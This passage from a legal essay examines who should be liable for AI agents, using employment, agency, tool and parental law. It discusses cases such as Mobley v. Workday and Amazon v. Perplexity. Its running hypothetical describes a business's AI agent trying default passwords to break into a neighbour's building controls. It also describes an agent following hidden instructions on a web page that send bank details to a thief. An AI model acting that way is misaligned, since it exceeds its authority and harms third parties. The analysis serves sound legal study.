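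However, a deployer usually has more influence than the firm that hired the crane, because it decides what to connect the agent to and whether a human must approve each step. In 2005 the English Court of Appeal held two firms liable for the same worker, a fitter's mate who crawled through ducting, broke a sprinkler pipe and flooded a factory. Men from both firms were supervising him, and either could have stopped him. The court divided the loss equally between the firms. Lior reaches a similar result for AI agents with several principals, each of whom would owe the victim the full amount.

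Whether the deployer or the developer is liable affects safety because a deployer can supervise an agent but cannot retrain it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) warns that liability for humans who cannot fully monitor or control their agents may seem "unfair, performative, and ineffective". If only deployers are liable, the developer bears some of the cost if deployers pay less for a dangerous agent or have a contract that lets them recover their losses from the developer.

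Suppose 1,000 small businesses use the same agent, and its tendency to break in gives each business a 1% chance per year of causing a $60,000 loss. The expected harm is $600 a year per business, or $600,000 a year in total. The developer could remove the tendency for $200,000.

| Who pays the victims | What the developer gains by removing the habit | Does it remove the habit? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | $600,000 | Yes |
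| The deployers, who all know about the habit | Up to $600,000 in higher prices | Yes |
| The deployers, of whom a quarter know | Up to $150,000 in higher prices | No |
| Both, in equal shares | At least $300,000 | Yes |

A bakery that knew about the habit would pay up to $600 more for an agent without it, but few bakeries could find out. Bakeries also have little bargaining power, so their contracts are unlikely to solve this problem.

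Making the developer the only employer also weakens each business's incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose each business could halve its risk by spending $100 to restrict what the agent can reach. That would prevent $300 of harm, but a business that never pays for accidents has no reason to do it. If the business and the developer shared liability equally, the precaution would save the business $150, more than the $100 it spent. But sharing gives each of them a weaker incentive than bearing all the harm would. If removing the habit cost $400,000, it would still be worth doing, but a developer that bore only half the harm might not do it.

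The price also affects how much people use the agent. Douglas (1929) describes the theory that losses caused by a firm's workers are an ordinary business cost, which customers normally end up paying. A developer liable as an employer would raise its prices, and customers would stop using agents for work that was not worth the higher price. This would work well only if the developer charged more for risky uses, such as controlling a building, than for drafting letters.

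### An agent with no private life

Lior argues that an AI agent can never act outside the scope of its employment because, unlike a human employee, it has no private life away from work. The American rule excludes from that scope an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve the employer at all, and she thinks an AI agent is incapable of this. If she is right, employers would be liable more widely for AI agents than for human employees, and courts would not have to decide whether an agent was on a "frolic", the traditional term for such independent conduct.

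But a company could also use the purpose test as an excuse. Suppose the bakery's agent reads a web page containing a thief's hidden instructions and follows them, sending the thief a supplier's bank details. The bakery would say that the agent was no longer working for it, just as the auditor was not working for Morrisons when he published the payroll. A developer might say the same of an agent whose training had left it with some aim of its own. Huberman cites a warning by the law professor David Vladeck that the relationship between principal and agent may break down once a machine decides for itself what to do. The further an agent departed from its instructions, the stronger the company's defence would then be, even though those are the cases in which the public most needs protection.

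The reasoning in the drydock case avoids this, because it depends on the risks of the enterprise and not on whom the sailor meant to serve. Huberman adapts it for machines, so that a deployer pays for harm within the characteristic risks of the agent's task. Following a stranger's hidden instructions is a well-known risk of letting an agent read web pages, so the bakery would be liable.

Huberman's own example of harm outside the scope of employment is less convincing. A car programmed to experiment with saving energy starts its engine in a closed garage to recharge its battery, and the exhaust fumes kill someone. Huberman suggests that this may fall outside the scope because it is not a driving accident. But the scope depends on who the employer is. His suggestion is reasonable if the employer is the car's owner, but not if it is the company that programmed the car to experiment, because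 strange experiments are the characteristic risk of that programming.

A victim can sue a human employee who acts outside the scope of employment, but may have nobody to sue when an AI agent does so. Courts would do better to use scope only to choose between possible employers. For example, what the hotel's copy of the agent does for the hotel is outside the scope of its work for the bakery but within the scope of its work for the hotel. If a hacker takes over an agent, Lior would treat the hacker as the principal for that occasion. Because hackers are hard to find, she would then turn to the designer or manufacturer, which was better able than the operator to keep the hacker out.

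### The employee and the five tests

Neither American nor English judges adopted this rule mainly to make people more careful. The drydock decision rested on fairness, and Burrows notes that English courts have not relied on deterrence. In their view, an enterprise that benefits from someone's work should pay for the wrongs done in the course of it. The rule still does well on most of the five tests if the developer is an employer. If the bakery is the only employer, the rule does not reach the developer, the party that could have removed the habit.

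The strongest result is that the developer benefits from any precaution that prevents break-ins, even one that a court cannot see. This is because the court judges the agent's break-in, which is fairly easy to do, and never has to judge the developer's research. The developer would benefit in the same way under strict liability, although here the court applies a standard of reasonable behaviour to the agent.

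The rule also gives the developer a reason to look for dangers, since an employer pays whether or not it knew of the employee's bad habits. In the $10 million example, a developer liable for every accident would expect to pay $200,000 without testing, or $150,000 with testing, including the cost of the tests. But an employer pays only for accidents in which the agent behaved wrongly. If the agent behaved wrongly in half of the accidents, and testing prevents blameless and wrongful accidents equally well, the developer expects to pay $100,000 whether or not it tests. If courts find a wrong in fewer than half of the accidents, the developer saves money by not testing.

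The share of accidents in which courts find a wrong also determines whether the rule restrains deployments that cost more than they are worth. If that share were below half, the deployment worth $100,000 to the developer, with a full cost of $150,000, would go ahead untested. If courts judged agents by a lenient human standard, the employer's rule would therefore lose much of its advantage over negligence. Lior's version avoids this by holding the principal liable for blameless accidents too, which goes beyond employment law.

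The florist also needs someone who can pay, and treating the agent as an employee does not give a small bakery the money. The bakery's insurance may not help either. Lior writes that a principal may be able to insure against vicarious liability but not against primary liability for an agent's acts. Since an AI agent cannot itself be liable, she considers its principal primarily liable, which could give an insurer grounds to refuse the claim. If the developer and the bakery each owed the full $60,000, the florist could collect it from the developer, which would then have to recover the bakery's share from the bakery.

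## Can an AI agent act for someone in the legal sense?

Employers' liability deals with wrongs, such as the damage to the florist's stock. Businesses also use AI agents to order goods, negotiate prices and answer customers, which raises the question of whether a business must keep a promise its AI agent made. For human representatives, agency law governs this question, as well as what the representative owes the business.

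### What makes someone an agent

American lawyers usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Courts do not have to follow it, but they often do. Its definition of agency requires that the agent act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that both agree to this. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning the agent must put the principal's interests ahead of its own.

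An agent's actual authority is the power the principal really gave it, including whatever the agent could reasonably take the instruction to cover. Desai and Riedl (2026) give an example in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. At 3 p.m. an employer hands an assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then takes a phone call before the assistant can ask any questions. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS charges $100 and the post office $75. An urgent request with no budget probably covers FedEx, in which case the employer must repay the $150. By the same test, the bakery's AI agent had no authority to turn off the florist's cooling, because no reasonable assistant would read that into an instruction to reduce electricity charges.

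Human agents have good reasons to stay within their authority. An agent who exceeds it may have to carry out the deal personally, lose pay or owe damages. An agent who hides that they are acting for a principal becomes a party to the contract, because the outsider could judge only the agent's ability to pay. Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, point out that these rules do not work on software, which cannot agree to an agency relationship and does not fear penalties. Making an AI agent a party to the contract would also not help the outsider, since it has no money.

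### DeMott's argument

Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, applied its definition to AI in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (May 2026). She describes an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and concludes that it is the legal agent of neither, because it is not a person, however independently it works. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, the legal scholar Mik (2026) summarises the paper and mostly agrees with it, adding that legal personality comes from a legislature's decision, not from technical complexity.

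DeMott also warns against borrowing selectively from agency law, because its terms depend for their meaning on the rules around them. For example, a company might say that a customer "authorised" everything an AI agent did, but ignore the control and loyalty that a principal is entitled to expect.

Desai and Riedl cite a 2011 book by Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who concluded that as software became more independent, the law would need to accept it as a legal person. Desai and Riedl oppose this because it could shield companies from liability. DeMott's argument concerns current law, and a legislature could still take Chopra and White's advice.

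DeMott nevertheless thinks that two doctrines from agency law, apparent authority and imputed knowledge, might be useful even if AI agents are only tools.

### Apparent authority

Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal must honour a deal it never authorised if it led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had authority to make it. This protects outsiders, who normally cannot see an agent's instructions. DeMott suggests that the doctrine could make a business liable when it presents an AI agent to the public as able to act for the business.

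Mik's first objection is that apparent authority requires the outsider to perceive two entities, a principal and an agent. Someone who deals with a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably thinks of it as Amazon, much as the tribunal in *Moffatt* treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. The doctrine is even harder to apply if the software works unseen in the background, or if the outsider is another AI agent. The objection is weaker for an AI agent that has its own name and email address and tells suppliers it needs to check with the owner.

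She also objects that the doctrine may be redundant, because the user of a tool is already liable for what it does. Suppose the bakery tells its AI agent to spend no more than $5,000 on flour, and the agent orders $9,000 worth.

| What the supplier knew | If a human agent had placed the order | If the AI agent is the bakery's tool |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery had said that this agent handles its orders, without mentioning a limit | The bakery must pay, because of apparent authority | The bakery must pay, because the order counts as its own |
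| The bakery had told the supplier about the limit | The bakery need not pay | The bakery probably need not pay, because the supplier knew the order was a mistake |
| The bakery had said nothing, but the agent claimed it could spend any amount | The bakery need not pay on the strength of that claim alone | The bakery probably must pay, because the claim counts as its own statement |

Mik seems right that outsiders do not need apparent authority, since in each case the supplier does at least as well under the tool view as under agency law. In the last case, the bakery would prefer agency law, because a human agent cannot create authority just by claiming to have it. The tool view gives the bakery more reason to set the spending limit in its payment system, where the AI agent cannot exceed it, than to rely on a written instruction.

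### Contracts made by machines

For decades, contract law has treated a machine's acts as those of its user. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a driver had an accident after the car's insurance had lapsed, and then paid the premium. State Farm's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident. The company tried to get out of the reinstatement, but a federal appeals court ruled that it was bound by it. The court reasoned that a computer does only what people program it to do, so the mistake was human.

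Legislatures later confirmed this approach. Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. An electronic agent under this Act is only an automated tool that someone uses, despite its name. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 also recognises such contracts if the machine's act is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

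The state law also lets a person who makes an error while dealing with a company's machine escape the transaction if the machine gave no chance to correct the error and the person acts promptly. But the rule protects people who deal with machines, so it would not help the bakery when its own AI agent orders too much flour.

In 2020, Singapore's highest court decided *Quoine v. B2C2*, a case about trades made between computer programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by computer program. In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems removed most of the offers from the market. B2C2's program then used a fallback price that its programmer had set for such situations, and sold ether for about 250 times the going rate. The buyers were customers whose positions the exchange's software was closing automatically. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

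A contract can fail if one side knew that the other was making a fundamental mistake, but neither side's staff were watching these trades. The majority therefore asked what B2C2's programmer had known or intended, from writing the program until the trades. The programmer had not expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine was in breach. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have let Quoine cancel them.

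The majority's approach depended on the program being deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. A programmer had chosen the fallback price in advance. Nobody chooses an AI agent's offers in advance, so a court would have to decide whether to consider the knowledge of the developer or of the business that instructed the agent. Mance's question is easier to answer for an AI agent because the court would not need to find a human who planned the offer.

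In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting, which has legal force only where a legislature enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's act to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other party cannot rely on an act that it knew, or should have known, the user could not reasonably have expected. If the bakery's AI agent agreed to pay 50 times the normal price for flour, the supplier probably could not enforce the deal, but an order for somewhat too much flour would stand.

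None of these rules applies to the developer, so the deployer bears the loss from a bad deal. Desai and Riedl expect the terms of service for AI agents to disclaim any guarantee of perfect operation, as software terms usually do, which would make it hard for the deployer to recover the loss from the developer.

### What an AI agent "knows"

Agency law also treats a principal as knowing the facts that its agent knows, if they are material to the agent's duties. If a bakery's purchasing manager learns that a batch of flour is contaminated, the bakery cannot defend itself by saying that the owner never heard about it. DeMott thinks that applying this doctrine of imputed knowledge to AI agents could simplify lawsuits. A victim would not have to find out which human at the company knew something, and it would matter less that AI systems are opaque.

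Mik is wary of this. A business might have to answer for everything its AI agent had processed or inferred, and perhaps for what it could have inferred. The doctrine also assumes that knowledge is held in a human brain, whereas an AI model stores what it has learned in the weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts. Extracting a particular fact from these weights is difficult, and people disagree about whether software can know anything.

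Her objection is convincing for what a model learned in training. A model may have been trained on recall notices for thousands of products, and it would be absurd to treat every business that uses it as having read them all. The objection is weaker for information an AI agent handles while working. If a log shows that the bakery's agent opened a message identifying the cooling unit as the florist's, a court would not need to examine the network's weights. It could impute only facts that are relevant to a task and appear in its records.

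Even this narrower rule would be demanding, because an AI agent can read thousands of messages overnight without telling anyone about the one that matters. But the bakery is better placed than the florist to make its agent pass on warnings, and the rule would give it a reason to. Under the rule for domestic animals, by contrast, a keeper benefits from not hearing about a danger. The main drawback is that businesses might keep fewer logs, unless courts held missing records against them.

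Even if AI agents are only tools, ordinary agency law treats the developer as knowing what its testers learned when they saw the agent try default passwords, because the testers are human employees.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged agent is a company that sells software. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He claims the tools discriminate against applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled.

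Workday was not the employer, so Mobley needed another way to bring it under the discrimination statutes. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting and advancing applicants. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these statutes, had filed a brief supporting Mobley's theory, which Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) calls a novel position.

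Agency law usually makes a principal liable for what its agent did, but here it makes the agent liable, because the federal anti-discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents. The ruling therefore applies to the company that designs the software and can correct it for all its customers. It is consistent with DeMott's argument, because Workday is a legal person.

The July 2024 agency ruling decided only that the claim could go ahead. In May 2025 the court let the age claims proceed provisionally as a collective action, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The court rejected Workday's argument that the tools might affect applicants differently at different employers, because Mobley had alleged a single policy of using Workday's recommendation system. In January 2026, HR Dive reports, Workday argued that the federal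 age statute does not let job applicants challenge a practice merely because it has a worse effect on older people.

The dispute over whether California's civil rights laws apply continued in June 2026. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called Workday's position "odd" because it would seem to expose the California company to the laws of all 50 states. Later that month, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company. The court had not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

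### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity is about whether a customer's permission to use a website extends to the customer's AI agent. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page, and that only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

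Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to label the traffic from Comet's assistant, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, and a similar California law. Perplexity argued that an assistant acting for a customer has the customer's permissions.

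In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, sided with Amazon. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), she found that an AI agent's access to a website might be unlawful once the website had prohibited it, even with the customer's permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she barred Perplexity's AI agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected, but the appeal court suspended her order during the appeal.

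Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which users had let another company into their Facebook accounts against Facebook's wishes. The appeal court gave the example of someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can refuse to let that person in, despite the friend's permission. At the Perplexity appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung also spoke of a user handing over a key, and said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia.

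On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction. The hacking statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and the court held that the assistant is a tool and not a person. It reasoned that the customer was the only one visiting Amazon's store, since Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. JOLT Digest notes that Amazon's claim therefore failed on the question of access. This meant the court did not have to decide whether a customer can pass on permission to an AI agent.

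McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, emphasises that the ruling is narrow. The judges said they were not creating new law for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the assistant's acts. The florist could therefore still sue a developer. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that courts may now examine exactly what a developer's servers do, without knowing when the developer becomes the one acting.

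If an AI agent runs on the developer's own servers and contacts websites from there, its access might count as the developer's. This uncertainty gives developers a reason to send the same traffic through their customers' computers, which could reduce the developers' legal risk without making the agent any safer.

Agency law might not have helped Perplexity much. A shopper can send a friend to a store, but the store can refuse to deal with people who shop for others. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. If it does, customers who send an AI agent may breach their contract with Amazon, even though they did not design the agent and may not know how it identifies itself.

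Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. It accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon can prove that Perplexity misdescribed how Comet works, it may be able to challenge the factual basis of the August ruling.

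### Agency law as a guide to design

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses agency law to identify what can go wrong when people delegate work. In one example, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user does not specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should report back or whether it may hire other agents. Principals have faced these problems for centuries. An agent usually knows more than the principal about what it is doing, has to use discretion, and may serve someone else's interests.

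Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents will work for AI agents. A business can pay a human agent by results, watch what the agent does, and sue or dismiss an agent who misbehaves. But pay and punishment do not motivate software in the same way, and people cannot easily monitor decisions that are very fast and hard to interpret. He therefore argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents more visible and clarify who is liable for them.

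Desai and Riedl agree that remedies designed for humans do not suit software, but they are more optimistic about technical remedies. They treat agency law as a list of goals for engineers. They think developers can build software that, unlike a human agent, has little room to ignore a duty to report. They also argue that Kolt neglects the outsiders who deal with agents. Agency law mostly relies on human agents to be honest about whom they represent, but software could let a supplier check an AI agent's principal and spending limit before accepting an order.

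They emphasize APIs, the interfaces through which one program makes requests of another. A store decides which requests its API accepts, so they argue that an AI agent cannot buy anything without the store's cooperation. That argument holds for an agent that has to use an API. But Kolt describes an OpenAI agent that types, clicks and scrolls in a browser much as a person would, and Comet's assistant also worked through ordinary web pages. Amazon did not cooperate with Comet and went to court to keep it out.

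Amazon's experience with Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, better supports Desai and Riedl's argument. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse and showed its users a message saying that unauthorised AI agents breached the store's conditions. Amazon also complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and Constantin reports that Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from the service. A large company can detect and block an unwelcome AI agent, but the florist's building had only a factory-default password. Developers can solve many of these problems through software design, but they may need the threat of liability to do so when the harm falls on strangers.

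Desai and Riedl find an important gap in computer science, which has no equivalent of the duty of loyalty. They propose that developers train AI agents to avoid conflicts of interest. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* shows why this may not be enough, with an example in which the developer intends the conflict. A developer can use instructions that the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour stores that share revenue with the developer.

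A court could instead ask whether the developer owes the shopper loyalty, since a company can be a legal agent, as the court accepted in *Mobley*. The developer's terms of service would probably deny any such relationship, but under the Restatement the parties' own label does not determine whether one exists. Control would be a bigger obstacle, because a principal must have the right to direct the agent, and a shopper can tell the software what to buy but has no say in how the developer configures it.

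## What if an AI agent were treated as a child?

In American and English law, parents are usually liable for harm their child causes only if they supervised the child carelessly. A textbook that the Michigan Supreme Court quoted in *Dortman v. Lester* calls this liability for the parent's "own wrong". People often mistakenly assume that parents are liable in the same way as employers, who must pay for many of their employees' wrongs even when they have been careful themselves.

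No court has yet decided an AI case by comparing the system with a child. The argument for doing so depends on how well rules written for families would work for companies.

### What American parents answer for

Many American courts follow section 316 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of tort law. That section requires a parent to take reasonable care to stop a minor child from intentionally harming others or creating an unreasonable risk of bodily harm. The duty applies only if the parent has reason to know that they can control the child, and knows or should know of the need and opportunity to do so.

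Courts have read section 316 narrowly. In the Illinois Appellate Court's *Lott v. Strang* (2000), a teenager, allegedly drunk, drove across the centre line and hit another car. He died, and a mother and her son were injured. His parents knew that he had hit a sheriff's car a year earlier, and the injured family argued that they should have taken away his keys. The court dismissed the claim against the parents. It found that one earlier accident had not given them reason to expect this one, and that section 316 does not require parents to regulate a child's behaviour all the time.

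The judges contrasted this with the case of a bank employee whose three-year-old pushed a silent alarm button at her workplace. Six days later a colleague told her to keep him away from it, but he pushed it again, and a police officer was injured answering the alarm. The officer had a valid claim because the mother knew exactly what might happen and was close enough to prevent it.

Parents may not be liable for a child's violence even if they know a lot about his violent past. In *Dinsmore-Poff v. Alvord* (1999), the Alaska Supreme Court considered the case of Brian Hall, who murdered two people with a stolen gun when he was 17. His mother and stepfather knew that he had been violent since early childhood and had shot a boy in the hand 21 months before the murders. They had put him through many treatment programmes and cooperated with his probation officer, but they did not enforce a curfew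 or regularly search his belongings. The court held that they were not liable. General knowledge of past misconduct was "necessary but not sufficient", and the victim's family also had to show that the parents had reason to know of a present need and opportunity to prevent imminent harm.

The Alaska judges surveyed decisions from other states and found that a good-faith effort to correct a child is usually enough for a parent to avoid liability. A California case was a rare exception. A nine-year-old boy had thrown rocks at people, houses and cars for more than a year. His mother made him write "I will not throw pebbles" repeatedly, but he later hit a girl in the eye with a rock. An appeal court held that a jury could find the mother liable, but not the father, because he had not known about the rock-throwing.

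The florist would have trouble with these rules. The bakery did not know that the agent had a habit of trying default passwords. The developer is more like the mother at the bank, because its testers had seen the habit but it did not know that the agent was about to try default passwords on the florist's estate. A court that followed the Alaska decision might therefore find the warning too general. California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 428. Parental Liability (Nonstatutory)* (2025), is more favourable to the florist, since it covers a parent who knew of a child's dangerous "habits or tendencies" and was able to control the child. The wording of section 316 is a further obstacle. Because the loss of the flowers is not bodily harm, the florist would have to argue that the agent had harmed it intentionally.

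### Statutes, and the law in France and Germany

Some legislatures have made parents pay for harm their children cause without proof that the parents were careless, but only up to a limit. Under section 1714.1 of the California Civil Code, a parent with custody and control of a minor shares liability for the minor's wilful misconduct. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Liability Limits of a Parent or Guardian* (2025), the limit has been $56,400 for each wrong since July 2025. If the child injures someone, the parent is liable under the section only for medical, dental and hospital costs. Parents remain liable under other laws too, so a victim who can prove careless supervision may recover more.

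Article 1242 of the French Civil Code makes parents strictly liable for damage their minor children cause, much as English law makes the keeper of a tiger strictly liable for damage the tiger causes. Parents can avoid liability only by proving that the harm resulted from an event beyond anyone's control or from the victim's own fault. In 2011, France's highest civil court held that the child need not have done anything wrong, as long as the child's act directly caused the harm.

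In June 2024 the same court decided a case about a 17-year-old who deliberately started several fires while staying with his father. The lower court had held only his mother liable, because he officially lived with her. The Conseil national des barreaux, the French national bar council, reports that separated parents are now both liable, even if the child lives with only one of them. A law of June 2025 wrote this rule into article 1242, with an exception for children whom a court or public authority has placed in someone else's care. The law also lets an insurer require parents to contribute to the victim's compensation in certain circumstances, so that insured parents still have a financial stake.

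Germany takes a middle course. Under section 832 of its Civil Code, a parent must pay for damage that their child unlawfully causes, unless the parent proves that they supervised the child properly or that proper supervision would not have prevented the damage. Anyone who takes over supervision by contract, such as a childminder, has the same responsibility.

If a court treated the developer as the agent's parent, the florist's claim for $60,000 would depend heavily on which country's rule it borrowed.

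| Rule for parents | What decides the florist's claim | Most it could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Section 316 | Whether the florist can prove that the developer knew of the danger, could have controlled the agent and was careless | $60,000 |
| California's statute | Whether the agent's break-in counts as wilful misconduct | $56,400 |
| Germany | Whether the developer can prove that it supervised the agent properly | $60,000 |
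| France | Whether the agent directly caused the damage | $60,000 |

A court cannot determine which standard of liability to apply just by comparing an AI agent with a child. Judges in Illinois and Paris could both accept the comparison and reach opposite results.

### Parents of school shooters

American prosecutors have taken parental duty furthest, by charging parents with killings that their children committed. Jennifer and James Crumbley were the first parents of an American school shooter to face such charges. Their son Ethan killed four students at Oxford High School in Michigan in 2021. An appeal court let the case go to trial, reasoning that the murders would not have happened if the parents had not bought him a gun, or had taken him home after school staff found his disturbing drawings (Michigan Public, 2023). Separate juries convicted each parent of four counts of involuntary manslaughter,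 and both were sentenced to 10 to 15 years (Court TV, *Judge upholds James and Jennifer Crumbley's convictions*).

In March 2026, a Georgia jury went further and convicted Colin Gray of second-degree murder for the deaths of two students and involuntary manslaughter for the deaths of two teachers. His son Colt, then 14, had killed them at Apalachee High School in September 2024 with a semi-automatic rifle that Gray had given him for Christmas. Second-degree murder in Georgia includes causing a child's death through cruelty to children, so the prosecution did not have to prove that Gray wanted anyone to die.

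According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Father who gave gun to Georgia high school shooter sentenced* (2026), Colt's mother had asked Gray weeks before the shooting to secure his guns. In July Judge Nicholas Primm sentenced Gray to 15 years in prison. Primm said Gray could have locked up the guns, kept ammunition out of the house or found counselling for his son, but did nothing while "the warning lights were flashing brighter and brighter".

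None of these parents knew what their sons were planning, so the convictions set a stricter standard for parents than the Alaska court did in 1999. But each parent had helped to provide a gun and then ignored signs of danger, so the convictions do not make it a crime just to have raised a killer. The nearest equivalent for AI is a business that sees its agent misuse one password and then gives it the login to the company's bank account. The developer that trained the agent would be in a similar position only if it had also supplied the dangerous access or ignored a warning it could have acted on.

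It is not yet clear how far this trend will go. Jennifer Crumbley has argued on appeal that she had no legal duty to control her son (CBS News, *Jennifer Crumbley asks appeals court to throw out her involuntary manslaughter convictions*). In another Michigan case, a judge dismissed an involuntary manslaughter charge against the mother of a teenage driver whose crash killed an 18-year-old. The dead man's mother is challenging the dismissal (Maxwell, 2026, *Grosse Pointe mother appeals dismissal of involuntary manslaughter case*).

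### The child's own carelessness and contracts

A child is a legal person, so a victim can also sue the child. Courts usually compare the child with a reasonable child of the same age, intelligence and experience. In *Mullin v Richards*, an English case from 1998, two 15-year-old girls were fencing with plastic rulers in class when one ruler snapped and a piece damaged one girl's eye. Her friend was not liable, because an ordinary 15-year-old would not have foreseen the injury.

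American courts make an exception for dangerous activities that adults normally carry out. In *Dellwo v. Pearson* (1961), a 12-year-old steering a motorboat ran over another boat's fishing line, and the reel broke and injured a woman's eye. The Minnesota Supreme Court held the boy to an adult's standard of care, because people on the water cannot tell whether a child is steering an approaching boat and could not protect themselves even if they knew.

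An AI agent cannot be sued, so a lower standard of care would matter only if a company were liable for the agent's wrongs, as an employer is for an employee's. The company would then owe less for an inexperienced agent than for a well-tested one, which would reward it for releasing agents early. The exception for adult activities would prevent most of this if courts applied it faithfully. Controlling a building's cooling is an adult activity, and the florist could not see what was operating the controls, just as a swimmer cannot see who is steering a boat.

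Minors can also cancel most of their contracts, except those for necessities such as food and clothing. This protects children from bad bargains but makes businesses wary of them. Judge Cook, dissenting in *Lott v. Strang*, observed that car dealers and insurers are usually reluctant to deal with minors for this reason. If the bakery could cancel its AI agent's flour order as a minor could, suppliers would refuse such orders or demand payment in advance.

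However, the law of minors, properly applied, would not give the bakery that power. A child who shops for a parent can bind the parent, because a representative does not need the legal capacity to make the same contract for themselves. The agent was buying flour for the bakery, so the bakery would have to pay.

### Scherer's suggestion and Lior's objections

Scherer suggested in 2016 that the law might give a new AI system very few rights and add more as it "matures", if it behaves well. Meanwhile, its owner would be liable, perhaps even criminally, for harm it caused in the owner's care. Lehman-Wilzig similarly suggested that rights and duties should grow with capability. Treating an agent as a child also takes account of upbringing, which the law on employees mostly ignores. An employer usually hires an adult whose character other people formed, whereas a developer forms the agent's habits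 itself.

The rules for parents and for keepers of domestic animals both depend on a known tendency, so Lior objects that they are fundamentally identical. But they impose different liability once the tendency is known. A keeper who knows that a dog bites is strictly liable for the next bite. Brian Hall's parents knew that he was violent but owed nothing, because they had made reasonable efforts. A developer would therefore be better off if a court treated the agent as a child instead of a dog.

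She also argues that an AI system does not grow up. The law treats a child's mischief partly as a matter of education, because the child will one day join adult society and parents are supposed to help with that. Her claim about AI systems seems right for most current agents. A developer may replace a model within months, and the next version can lose good habits as well as bad ones. Improvement across versions comes from the developer's engineering, so there is no reason for neighbours to bear the losses from mistakes along the way.

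Lior's third difficulty is that nobody can say who the parent is when there are several candidates, such as the owner, operator, designer, trainer and programmer. Foreign law suggests that this is manageable. The French court held both parents liable for the fires although the boy was staying with only one of them, and German law extends liability to people who take over supervision by contract. A legislature could similarly make the developer liable as the parent and the bakery liable as a childminder, each for the full loss. American law is less helpful because liability depends first on what each supervisor knew.

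Finally, Lior points out that people do not have children to get their commands carried out. The florist's loss is the same whatever the agent was for, but the agent's purpose matters in deciding whether a company deserves the leniency shown to parents.

### Learner drivers

Scherer's suggestion combines gradual independence with a parent's liability, but a legislature could adopt gradual independence without lenient liability. The law already does this for young drivers. A teenager typically begins with a permit that requires an adult in the car and gets a full licence later, but must meet the same standard of care as an adult while driving. In California, a parent who signs a minor's licence application also shares liability for the minor's driving up to a fixed limit, as Plaintiff Magazine's *Bad parenting does not always equal tort liability* explains.

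An AI agent could progress in the same way. The bakery's agent might at first only read the electricity meter. After passing tests, it might adjust the bakery's heating with a manager's approval, and later without it. The developer would sign for the agent at each stage, as the parent does, but would be liable for all the damage, however large. Each stage would permit a company to use its software in certain ways, so the agent would need no rights of its own and would not have to become a legal person.

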